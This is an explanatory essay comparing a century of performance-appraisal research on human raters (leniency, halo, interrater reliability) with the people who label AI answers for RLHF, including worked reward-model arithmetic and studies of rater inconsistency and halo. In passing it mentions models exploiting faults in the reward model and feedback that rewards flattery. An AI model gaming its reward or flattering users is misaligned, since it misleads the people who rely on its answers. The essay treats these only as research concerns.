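# What performance appraisal research can teach about the human raters behind AI feedback

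## Two kinds of rating: employees at work and answers from an AI

In performance appraisal, a supervisor typically scores an employee about once a year on a fixed set of dimensions, as *What has Performance Management Scholarship Told Us?* describes it, and the employer uses the scores to decide on raises, promotions and dismissals. Psychologists have studied the practice for about a century, in large part because it works less well than employers hope. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now depend on similar judgements. They pay people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, and they train the model on the picks. In both cases a person judges a piece of work and records the judgement, so the mistakes that psychologists found in appraisal may also turn up in AI feedback, and some of the cures may work there too.

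### A century of research on appraisal

A supervisor rating an employee has to watch the person work for a year, gather what others noticed, weigh it all, and set aside earlier opinions of the person, usually with little or no training. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane, who argued for abolishing ratings in a printed debate, *Background to the Debate (Pulakos)* (2016), think this is virtually impossible to do well.

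For most of the twentieth century, researchers hoped that better forms would improve appraisals. They treated the appraisal as a sort of test and looked for errors in it, according to *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of the field by the US National Research Council. Some raters scored everyone higher than the work deserved (leniency), some gave nearly everyone the same score (range restriction), and others let an overall impression of a person influence their scores on qualities they were meant to rate separately (halo). Many scholars blamed the early scales, which offered little more than a line marked with numbers or adjectives, so psychologists designed more explicit ones. The most admired was the behaviourally anchored rating scale of 1963, which illustrates its points with examples of good and poor work.

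By the late 1970s, appraisal researchers had become discouraged. Ilgen and Favero (1983), in *Methodological Contributions of Person Perception to Performance Appraisal*, recall that many colleagues had thought the anchored scale was the final answer to appraisal, then found it not much better than other formats. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles from three leading journals and found that they defined and measured the same rating errors inconsistently. That same year, Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed hundreds of studies, found no unequivocal evidence for any one format and called for a moratorium on format research, according to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*.

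Landy and Farr wanted psychologists to study the rater's thinking instead. *Performance Appraisal Process Research in the 1980s* (Ilgen, Barnes-Farrell and McKellin, 1993) credits them and a 1981 paper by Jack Feldman with turning the field in that direction. The new work studied what a supervisor notices, how memory stores it, and what the supervisor recalls at the end of the year. A supervisor who has classed someone as a "typical new recruit" may later recall what such recruits do rather than what this one did. The National Research Council concludes from such research that supervisors seem to turn behaviour into judgements of character as they go along, and to remember the judgements. When a form later asks about specific behaviour, they may reconstruct it from those judgements, which would help to explain why better forms were disappointing.

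A third phase began around 1991, when Kevin Murphy and Jeanette Cleveland argued that researchers had misdiagnosed the problem. They held that most supervisors can tell good work from bad but have reasons to record something else, because a low score reduces the employee's pay and damages the supervisor's working relationship with them. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Understanding Performance Appraisal*, their model treats many apparent failings of appraisal as sensible adaptations to the setting. Practical work shifted in the same direction. Latham and Mann (2006) wrote that psychologists knew how to build sound scales and were now finding out how to get managers to use them.

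One idea from the National Research Council's review connects these phases. In an ordinary test the instrument is the test paper, but in an appraisal it is the scale together with the person who fills it in. Nobody can separate the two, because "the scale does not measure performance; people measure performance using scales." Early research worked on the scale, and the later phases studied the rater, first what the rater can do and then what the rater wants to do.

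Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane call performance rating a failed experiment. Their opponents in the debate, Adler, Campion and Grubb, answer that organisations judge people whether or not they call it rating, and that many firms that boast of having dropped ratings still ask managers to enter a percentage for each raise. That answer seems right, and it applies with more force to AI developers, who need somebody's judgement wherever nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Developers can also learn from the field's long record of failed remedies, and from what it knows about why they failed, before trying the same ones again.

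### How human judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that brought human judgement into language models. Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current text dated February 2026). Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model.

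InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers. In the second, they ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons each time, and the resulting dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a reward model trained to imitate the contractors' judgement supplied the scores.

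The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences.

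Lambert illustrates style with a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation and gets either a warm answer (A) or a curt one (B). Suppose the advice in both is equally sound, and a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will prefer A. Suppose that only 60 of 100 raters choose A. For each choice, training penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that choice, which is 0.31 for each rater who picked A and 1.31 for each who picked B. The total penalty is smallest when the prediction matches the real split, so training narrows the gap between the scores until σ(gap) = 0.60, which happens at ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The final gap reflects the share of raters who preferred A, but not their reasons.

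In the third step, an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. To keep the model from exploiting faults in the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. If the model can give only A or B, and training runs all the way to the optimum, the final odds of A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the model starts out giving each answer half the time, then with β = 1 it ends up giving the warm answer 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, matching the raters' split. A weaker penalty amplifies the raters' mild preference. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives the warm answer 98% of the time.

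The habits that raters share matter mainly because they do not average out over many thousands of labels, as careless slips in both directions tend to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about raters under stress. Its claim that stress shifts preferences is still a hypothesis, but the reasoning about averages holds for any shared tendency. The paper calls a preference label a "situated record of comparative judgment" and denies that it measures quality directly, which is close to what the National Research Council wrote about appraisal scales. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces part of the difficulty to the method's origins. Engineers developed its optimisation tools for control problems in which success has a definite meaning, such as using the least energy.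 Human preferences drift and have no such fixed optimum.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. People still judge answers at many points. Lambert describes raters who compare two answers on a five-point or eight-point scale and raters who score single answers from 1 to 5. Developers usually reduce the comparisons to a plain choice before training. Chat applications collect thumbs up and thumbs down from users and sometimes show them two answers to choose from. Specialist vendors supply much of the paid work. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. People also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge then applies. The balance between human and AI judgements in training the latest models is not public.

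Researchers also check AI judges. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human raters and a language model used the same rubric to score feedback written by teaching assistants and by a language model. The AI judge scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than the human raters did, and the AI-written feedback higher. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) checks AI raters against physicians' annotations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) comes closest to the appraisal tradition, because it applies measures of severity and halo devised for human essay markers to AI markers. Researchers have therefore already begun to borrow from work on human raters, though they are using it to study AI raters.

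### The two settings side by side

| Condition | Annual appraisal | Rating of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A year of work, mostly from memory | Both answers in full on the screen |
| Relationship | A colleague with a past and a future | An anonymous text |
| Consequences for the ratee | Pay, promotion, dismissal | None for the answer; later users live with the trained model |
| The rater's pay and interests | A salary, few rewards for accuracy, and a stake in how the team looks | Often contract or piece work; a client may refuse careless work |
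| Volume | A few people, once a year | Up to hundreds or thousands of items per rater |
| Use of the ratings | Decisions about one person | Developers optimise a model against them |

Some of these contrasts are very large. In the 2016 debate Pulakos, the moderator, cites a finding that managers spend about 210 hours a year on appraisal and related duties, usually for a small group of people. If the InstructGPT contractors had split their prompts evenly, each would have ranked answers to about 800 prompts. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane report that 89% of companies link pay to ratings, whereas an AI's answer has no pay for a rating to affect. The rater's own pay also works differently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a research project that recruited raters online, told them the task would take three to four minutes and warned that submissions without enough detail or care "cannot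 be accepted". Few managers face a similar warning when they fill in an appraisal form.

The right-hand column describes a paid rater, and ordinary users fit it less well. A user who clicks the thumbs-down button wrote the question, may hold firm views on it, and may talk to the same model again tomorrow. In this respect the user is more like a supervisor than a paid rater is. Lambert mentions the open question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

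### When a finding should carry over

Appraisal researchers faced their own problem of borrowed findings when they began to study how raters think, because they took most of their ideas from social psychologists who studied how people form impressions of one another. Ilgen and Favero approved of the borrowing but warned against accepting a result on "little more than an intuitive judgment that the problems seem similar". They identified features of real appraisal that the borrowed experiments tended to leave out. Supervisor and employee have a shared past and must keep dealing with each other. Supervisors also see the results of an employee's actions, which influence their judgment. In one study, nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed rail down quite differently depending on whether the patient fell out. The supervisor's own standing often depends on how well the employee does.

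Many of those experiments used what Ilgen and Favero call "paper people": students read a packet of information about a stranger they would never meet, then judged that person. This was a serious weakness for studying supervisors, but it looks more like an advantage for studying AI feedback, because a contractor who compares two anonymous texts is doing something close to what those students did. Some laboratory findings that applied poorly to offices may therefore apply fairly well to annotation platforms.

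The same caution suggests a test for each finding. An appraisal bias should appear in preference data when the condition that causes it is present there, and a remedy should work when it acts on that condition. For example, Latham and Mann attribute uniformly high scores to managers' discomfort with appraising their staff. Contractors who rate AI answers have no colleague to face, so preference data should not show inflation from this source, and a remedy that makes appraisal meetings less painful would not help. Bias from wanting to satisfy whoever checks the work could still appear, because contractors also have someone to satisfy.

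The test depends on correctly identifying why ratings go wrong, and psychologists still disagree about whether poor ratings come mainly from raters who cannot judge well or from raters who would rather not. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a contractor with no stake in the outcome. A bias can also have several causes, so removing one leaves the others in place. The test also cannot anticipate problems that appraisal researchers never encountered, such as one Lambert lists, in which the opening words of an answer have an outsized effect on the choice. Where someone has measured a bias directly in preference data, that measurement should count for more than the test's prediction.

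Sometimes nobody can tell whether the condition is present. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF datasets typically hold the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a time stamp and less reliably with a code for the rater. They usually lack the rater's workload, breaks and earlier reading that day, and one would need these facts to apply anything psychologists know about tired or hurried judges.

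## How much of a rating comes from the rater

When two supervisors score the same employee, their scores usually differ, and either supervisor might well give a different score a month later. Psychologists use these two kinds of disagreement to estimate how much of a rating reflects the employee and how much reflects the rater. In most studies the rater's share is at least as large as the employee's. Researchers disagree about how much of that share is error.

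### Splitting a score into parts

Take a seven-point scale with an average score of 4.0, and suppose that a supervisor, Omar, gives an employee, Dana, a 5 for teamwork. One can think of that 5 as a sum:

score = average + general level + quality + rater's level + rater's view + random error

5.0 = 4.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4

Only two of the amounts added to the average are about Dana. She works better than most people (+0.6), and her teamwork is slightly better than the rest of her work (+0.2). Omar scores everybody generously (+0.5), but he thinks less of Dana than other supervisors do (−0.7). The last 0.4 is chance, perhaps because Omar was in a good mood that morning.

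Nobody can read these parts off a single score. A researcher who has many employees, several raters for each and preferably a second round of ratings can estimate how much each part varies from case to case. If the parts are unrelated, their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up:

V(score) = V(general level) + V(quality) + V(rater's level) + V(rater's view) + V(random error)

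Researchers can split ratings this way using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory also requires them to state which parts they count as signal and which as error, and much of the argument about appraisal depends on that choice.

Suppose the total variance in a company is 100, made up of 45 for general level, 7 for the quality, 12 for the rater's level, 17 for the rater's view and 19 for chance. Two supervisors who rate the same employee have only the first two parts in common, so their scores correlate at 52/100, or .52. A supervisor who rates the same people again later repeats everything except the chance part, so the two rounds correlate at 81/100, or .81. The difference, .29, is the rater's share. (This assumes that each employee has a different pair of supervisors. If the same two rated everyone, Omar's generosity would raise all his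 scores equally and leave the correlation alone, which would then be 52/88, or .59.)

### What studies of supervisors found

The five shares in that example are invented, but the two correlations are real averages from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), which pooled earlier research. Two supervisors' ratings of overall job performance correlated .52 on average, across 40 studies. Ratings by the same supervisor at two different times correlated .81 on average, across only 12 studies. On every aspect of performance the paper examined, raters agreed with themselves more than with each other.

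The figure of .52 became standard. *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014) defended it by listing other estimates, which ranged from .45 to .60. The paper interpreted .52 to mean that 52% of the variance in a supervisor's ratings reflects true performance and 48% is error. If so, a single supervisor's rating correlates at √.52, or .72, with the employee's true performance.

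Two newer reviews put the average higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, objected that older studies often compared a direct supervisor with somebody more senior, who was not as well placed to judge. When they kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, the average was .65 (somewhat lower for ratings made in normal company use than for ratings made for research). Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also found .65, from 132 samples and with a method that keeps a few very large studies from dominating. Their average was .57 for managers and .68 for everyone else, and they advise against using any single figure. If one is needed anyway, .65 now looks like a better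 guess than .52, though it still leaves about a third of the variance unshared.

A correlation between two raters doesn't show what makes up the part they don't share, so researchers need designs with more raters to find out. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two datasets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager rated each manager on three qualities. The raters' idiosyncratic tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other. The manager's performance, general and specific together, accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

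*Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites the 21% to 25% as the part of a rating that belongs to the person rated. The estimate is low partly because the design credits the manager only with what bosses, peers, subordinates and the manager all see in common. *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) also warns that the model Scullen and colleagues used has produced misleading results in similar work. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) fits a different model, in which people in the same role can share a view of the employee. In that model, the shared view explained 22% of the variance and the individual rater still explained about 58%, while general performance explained only 3.5%. The employee's share therefore depends much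 more on the choice of model than the rater's share does.

The most detailed split for supervisors alone comes from Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, who reanalysed ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 at other British firms. Across both samples, general performance explained more than 27% of the variance, effects involving the rater more than 49%, and the separate qualities between 1% and 11%. (The small share for separate qualities is one reason to suspect halo.)

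The split depends on how much the ratings are averaged. In the manufacturer's data, a supervisor's score on one quality was an average over about 16 questions, which removes most of the random error. Of the remaining variance, 29% was general performance and 70% involved the rater. After the researchers averaged across all qualities and about two supervisors per manager, each share was about 50%. In this sample, they could also separate how generously a supervisor rated employees overall from the supervisor's view of a particular employee. Overall generosity explained 17% to 22% of the variance, and the view of the particular employee explained 26% to 34%. Correcting for generous and harsh supervisors would therefore remove only the smaller part of the rater's influence.

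### Is the rater's share error?

The answer affects how good hiring tests look, because psychologists evaluate them by how well the scores predict supervisors' ratings. If part of a rating is error, the observed correlation understates how well the test predicts real performance, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Counting more of the disagreement between raters as error lowers the reliability and so raises the corrected correlation. In Shen and colleagues' table, tests of general mental ability correlate at .37 with ratings. Correcting for a reliability of .52 raises this to .51, while a reliability of .80 would raise it only to .41.

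Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that rater differences are systematic and so cannot count as random measurement error. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two supervisors, one who sees an employee with clients and one who sees her managing logistics. If she is better with clients, the supervisors should rate her differently, and both ratings would be accurate.

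Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that correlations between raters do measure reliability, and that error need not be random. Leniency, halo and passing moods distort a rating, and a second rater is unlikely to repeat them in the same form. They thought Murphy and DeShon had confused whether a measurement is repeatable with whether it measures the right thing, and that this confusion led to the "nihilistic" conclusion that psychologists can have no proper measurement models. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* that generalizability theory is such a model, and a more realistic one than treating two supervisors as interchangeable copies of one test.

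Shen and colleagues give a practical reason to side with Schmidt. An employer hires for the organisation, and the employee may work under several supervisors over the years, so the employer should care about what supervisors would generally agree on. That seems right for hiring, but it works less well for feedback, where an employee may want to know that she is good with clients and poor at logistics.

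Nobody has measured directly how much of the rater's share reflects real differences in what raters saw. Jackson and colleagues offer an approximation based on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises. In those centres, 34% to 38% of the variance came from assessors noticing that candidates did better in some exercises than in others. When Jackson and colleagues reclassified that proportion of supervisors' rater variance as real information, reliability rose from .50 to as much as .69 in one sample and from .49 to .66 in the other. The approximation is rough because the original figure was a share of all the variance in assessment-centre scores, and they applied it to rater variance alone.

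In the same paper, Michael Burke and colleagues looked at occupations such as healthcare and workplace safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time in the same setting. They provisionally put agreement at about .80. Some of the increase over .52 or .65 may come from the tasks, which could be easier to judge than a manager's performance over a year. But higher agreement is also what we would expect if supervisors disagree partly because they see different things.

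### What 73% agreement means

Raters judging the same AI answers always see the same thing. When they choose between two answers, their agreement is usually measured as the share of pairs on which two raters pick the same one. A figure of 73% would sound mediocre, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

It can mean that each rater is quite good. Assume that one answer in every pair is truly better, that both raters pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

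agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1))/2, or about 0.84, which means each rater is right about 84% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, in which both raters usually pick the worse answer, and we can't rule it out from agreement alone.

The estimate of 84% falls quickly if raters share a mistake. If the worse answer in a fifth of the pairs is longer and more confident, and it fools every rater, they all agree on those pairs. Total agreement is still 73% if each rater is right on about 79% of the remaining pairs, but raters are then right on only 63% of all pairs rather than 84%.

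The difficulty of the pairs matters too. If 46% of pairs are obvious and the other 54% are toss-ups, two raters will also agree 73% of the time, but each will be right 73% of the time instead of 84%. A difference in accuracy between the raters changes their average accuracy less. Two raters who are right 95% and about 76% of the time produce the same agreement, though a developer would want to know which rater is more accurate.

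The assumption that one answer is truly better can also be wrong. Suppose that 84% of people prefer short answers, 16% prefer long ones, and everyone always chooses according to taste. Two random raters will then agree on 73% of pairs, as in the first case, even though nobody has made an error. Psychologists arguing about supervisors' ratings face the same ambiguity.

A second judgement from the same rater would distinguish the first case from the last. Raters who make independent errors on each judgement agree with themselves only 73% of the time, no more often than with anyone else, while raters with firm tastes almost always agree with themselves. Supervisors fall in between, as the averages of .52 and .81 show. The comparison is harder to make for AI answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used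 preference datasets rarely include two judgements of the same answer by the same person.

### Do raters of AI answers agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow at least a partial check. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people judged how harmful various requests to an AI were, both on 100-point scales. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%.

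Those two figures probably overstate the problem. The PRISM pairs were matched by prompt, and a person who gives different answers different scores is doing the job properly. The paper's main count for PRISM is 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, and only 65 of those 136 had the same answer both times. (A robustness check in the appendix finds 55% inconsistent in a far larger pool of about 44,000 pairs.) In PluriHarms, the researchers themselves judged that the two prompts differed in harmfulness in four of the seven matched pairs.

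The narrower results are more convincing. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. For these prompts, 71% of the paired ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

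In PRISM, 44 inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. One person scored "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

- They labelled 25 non-attitudes, a term from opinion research for answers that people give without having an opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random replies.
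- Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever catches their attention. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. It might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
- Four looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question.
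- The last seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

The sorting depends on the researchers' reading of each case. It also covers only cases that differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves on identical answers.

The paper's most quoted result uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they divided the variance of that person's scores by the variance expected from random selections of the same number of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the spread of the scores, and lower ratios count as more consistent. Most raters had ratios below 1.

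The more consistent half of the raters judged the prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half, and across individuals the ratio correlated at −.65 with average harm ratings. If inconsistency were only random noise, it would not go with lower ratings. But some of the raters classed as inconsistent may be paying closer attention. Privacy requests range from innocent to alarming, and somebody who scores them accordingly will have a high variance within the theme and, because some of the scores are low, a lower average.

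To see how this affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when all five raters came from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when all five came from the inconsistent half. These add up to 28, which is close to 18.6% if the dataset has about 150 prompts. If the reported figure is that sum, the filtering alone changed about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the choice of raters changes a noticeable share of safety labels, but nobody has yet shown that filtering makes a better reward model.

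Hiring better raters may not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from age, education, politics, personality and other traits, with almost no success. In their model of the PluriHarms data, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance left over, and lasting differences between raters for only about a tenth. They also report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

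### Noise or values

AI researchers are having an argument similar to the one between Schmidt and Murphy. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers currently train the reward model to predict the majority choice and discard or give less weight to pairs on which raters disagree, which treats disagreement as error. Researchers who work on "pluralistic alignment" reply that people have different values, and they propose reward models that represent the spread of opinion or adapt to each user. Ghafouri and colleagues say that neither side first checks whether the recorded choices reflect any preference at all, and some may not.

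One reason to take supervisors' disagreement seriously is that they may have seen the employee in different situations. This doesn't apply to two raters of an AI answer, who have read the same words. If they disagree, and each would give the same verdict again, they may differ in values, in some habit such as liking long answers, or in how they read the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. If they read the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions rather than personalise the model.

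We cannot separate these three by asking people twice, because a rater with a fixed bias gives the same answer both times. Asking twice can measure how much of the disagreement is chance, which neither side in either argument wants to keep. For the rest, the reasoning Shen and colleagues apply to employers seems a sensible default. A model that has to serve everyone should learn mainly what raters have in common, while a model that adapts to its user has more reason to learn an individual's stable view.

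For this check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They say each rater needs 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate. In their example, repeats add only 500 judgements to a job of 10,000 and $250 to a budget of $5,000. If several people also judge each item, a developer can separately estimate how much of a rating comes from the rater's stable tendencies and how much is random, as psychologists have done with supervisors since the 1990s.

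## Halo: one overall impression colouring every score

An appraisal form may ask for separate scores on planning, writing and teamwork, but the scores tend to rise and fall together. This is why the separate qualities explained so little of the variance in Jackson and colleagues' data. One possible reason the scores move together is halo, in which a supervisor's general opinion of an employee influences every score.

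Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises how later psychologists defined it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used it to mean the influence of an overall evaluation on judgements of particular attributes, even when the rater has enough evidence to judge each one separately. Cooper (1981) extended the term to any correlation between ratings of two independent attributes. The influence Nisbett and Wilson describe happens in the rater's mind, where nobody can observe it. Researchers can calculate Cooper's correlation from the scores, but they can't call it halo unless they know how the attributes are really related.

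### How an impression replaces the details

Halo arises partly because supervisors tend to remember their judgement of a person rather than the behaviour behind it. A supervisor who remembers an employee as dependable may give her planning and writing the scores he would expect a dependable person to deserve.

Supervisors may think in such broad terms from the start. According to the National Research Council, Walter Borman found in 1987 that supervisors' own ideas of good performance consisted of categories such as "maturity and responsibility" and had little to do with the specific tasks that job analysts list. The council's review also describes a 1971 study of middle managers in which raters scored personality traits more consistently than job functions such as planning. The trait scores also showed more halo, so consistent ratings don't prove that raters judge each quality separately.

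Someone comparing two AI answers has both texts on the screen, so forgetting should cause much less halo. But raters can also rely on an overall impression when they lack information. A rater who doesn't know whether a medical answer is correct may judge its correctness by how well it reads.

### True halo and illusory halo

Some of the correlation between qualities is real. People who plan carefully may also write carefully. Psychologists call this true halo, and they call the part that raters add illusory halo. The table shows two invented firms whose supervisors produce identical ratings.

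| Pair of qualities | Correlation in the ratings, both firms | True correlation, firm A | True correlation, firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing | .60 | .60 | .20 |
| Planning and teamwork | .50 | .50 | .00 |
| Writing and teamwork | .40 | .40 | −.20 |

At firm A, supervisors' scores exactly match their employees' true qualities. At firm B, supervisors raise all three scores for employees they like and lower them for employees they dislike. If this liking is unrelated to the true qualities and varies as much as each of them does, it makes up half the variance of every score and turns a true correlation of ρ between two qualities into (ρ + 1)/2. Good writers at firm B are slightly worse at teamwork, but their ratings suggest they are better. Someone who has only these forms can't tell which firm they came from.

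A second supervisor can help us tell the two firms apart. We could correlate one supervisor's score for planning with the other's score for writing. At firm A the correlation would still be .60. At firm B it would drop to .10 if the two supervisors like different people. If they like the same people, perhaps because those people are charming, it would stay at .60 and the second supervisor wouldn't help. Shared impressions are a particular worry with AI feedback, because every rater of an answer sees the same length, layout and tone.

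Kevin Murphy has long objected to using halo as a test of ratings. He and his allies in the 2016 debate pointed out that outside the laboratory we usually can't know how strongly the scores ought to correlate. Laboratory researchers can show everyone the same filmed performance and compare the ratings with experts' scores. Murphy's side concluded from such work that measures of halo and other rating errors are virtually useless as guides to accuracy. They also thought that efforts to suppress halo might make ratings worse. Suppose an employee deserves a 5 on all three qualities, but a supervisor who has just heard a warning about halo gives her a 6, a 5 and a 4. This makes the scores look less affected by halo, but two of the three are now wrong.

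Murphy is right that low halo is a poor goal in itself, but illusory halo can still do harm, especially when the overall impression comes from something other than the quality that matters.

### Supervisors who rated knowledge more than work

According to the National Research Council, John Hunter pooled 14 studies in 1983, 4 of military jobs and 10 of civilian ones, to find out what supervisors' ratings depend on. The studies compared the ratings with measures such as job knowledge tests and job samples, in which employees do part of the work under observation. Hunter concluded that knowledge affected the ratings about twice as much as performance did. Ratings correlated with performance at .35 after correction for unreliability, but he thought this was largely because supervisors noticed who knew the job. A large US Army project later found a similar correlation of .36 after correction,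 or .20 before it.

Robert Guion, who had nearly decided that appraisal was only good for public relations, was encouraged that ratings reflected ability at all. He offered two explanations for why supervisors' ratings gave weight to knowledge. One is that a job sample measures how well people work when watched, while a supervisor may be rating how they work on an ordinary day. In that case, the ratings are better than they look. The other is that supervisors mostly meet their staff in conversation, which reveals more about what people know than about what they do. Guion suggested that such ratings might really measure how trainable an employee is.

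The explanation about conversation also applies to AI feedback. A rater who reads an answer about tax law sees at once whether it is clear, detailed and confident, but would have to do research to find out whether it is true. The rater may be worse off than the supervisor, because job knowledge at least helps people do the job, whereas a language model can state a false claim fluently.

### Do raters of AI answers show halo?

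Most preference data record one choice per pair, so they don't show how raters judged separate qualities. In the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 raters, who scored each answer independently. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for each answer, and discarded roughly half of the annotations as unreliable.

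| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 |

Halo could be present despite the low figures for complexity and verbosity. A long or complex answer is not necessarily a good one, so a rater influenced by halo has no particular reason to score a pleasing answer high on either. Halo should show up in correctness and coherence, which are always good, and those are the attributes with high correlations. *HelpSteer2* attributes the rise for correctness to the newer models' coherence. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on correctness, which would make the stronger correlation true halo.

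The .94 correlation is still suspiciously high. In the final *HelpSteer2* data, raters agreed with each other at about .79 on both correctness and helpfulness (on a kappa statistic, which here behaves much like a correlation). If a rater's mistakes on the two scores were unrelated, the scores could correlate at no more than about .79, or .92 after averaging three raters, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. So the mistakes are probably related, although .94 is only slightly above .92. A rater charmed by an answer would overrate both its correctness and its helpfulness, but so would a rater who missed an error and reasonably concluded that the answer was helpful.

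*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this more directly. Online workers marked specific errors in AI answers, which occasionally included an answer the same model had written to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been about as factual as the others, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, but not for repetition or formatting, which are easier to see. The researchers suspect that people decided the answer was bad and then assumed it contained mistakes. If so, halo can occur even when raters haven't had a year to forget what they saw, and it mainly affects qualities that are hard to check.

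### Length and formatting

A good layout produces halo when it makes the rater think better of an answer's facts. Preferring the answer because its layout makes it easier to use is not halo. A record of raters' choices can show how much presentation matters overall, but it can't separate these two effects.

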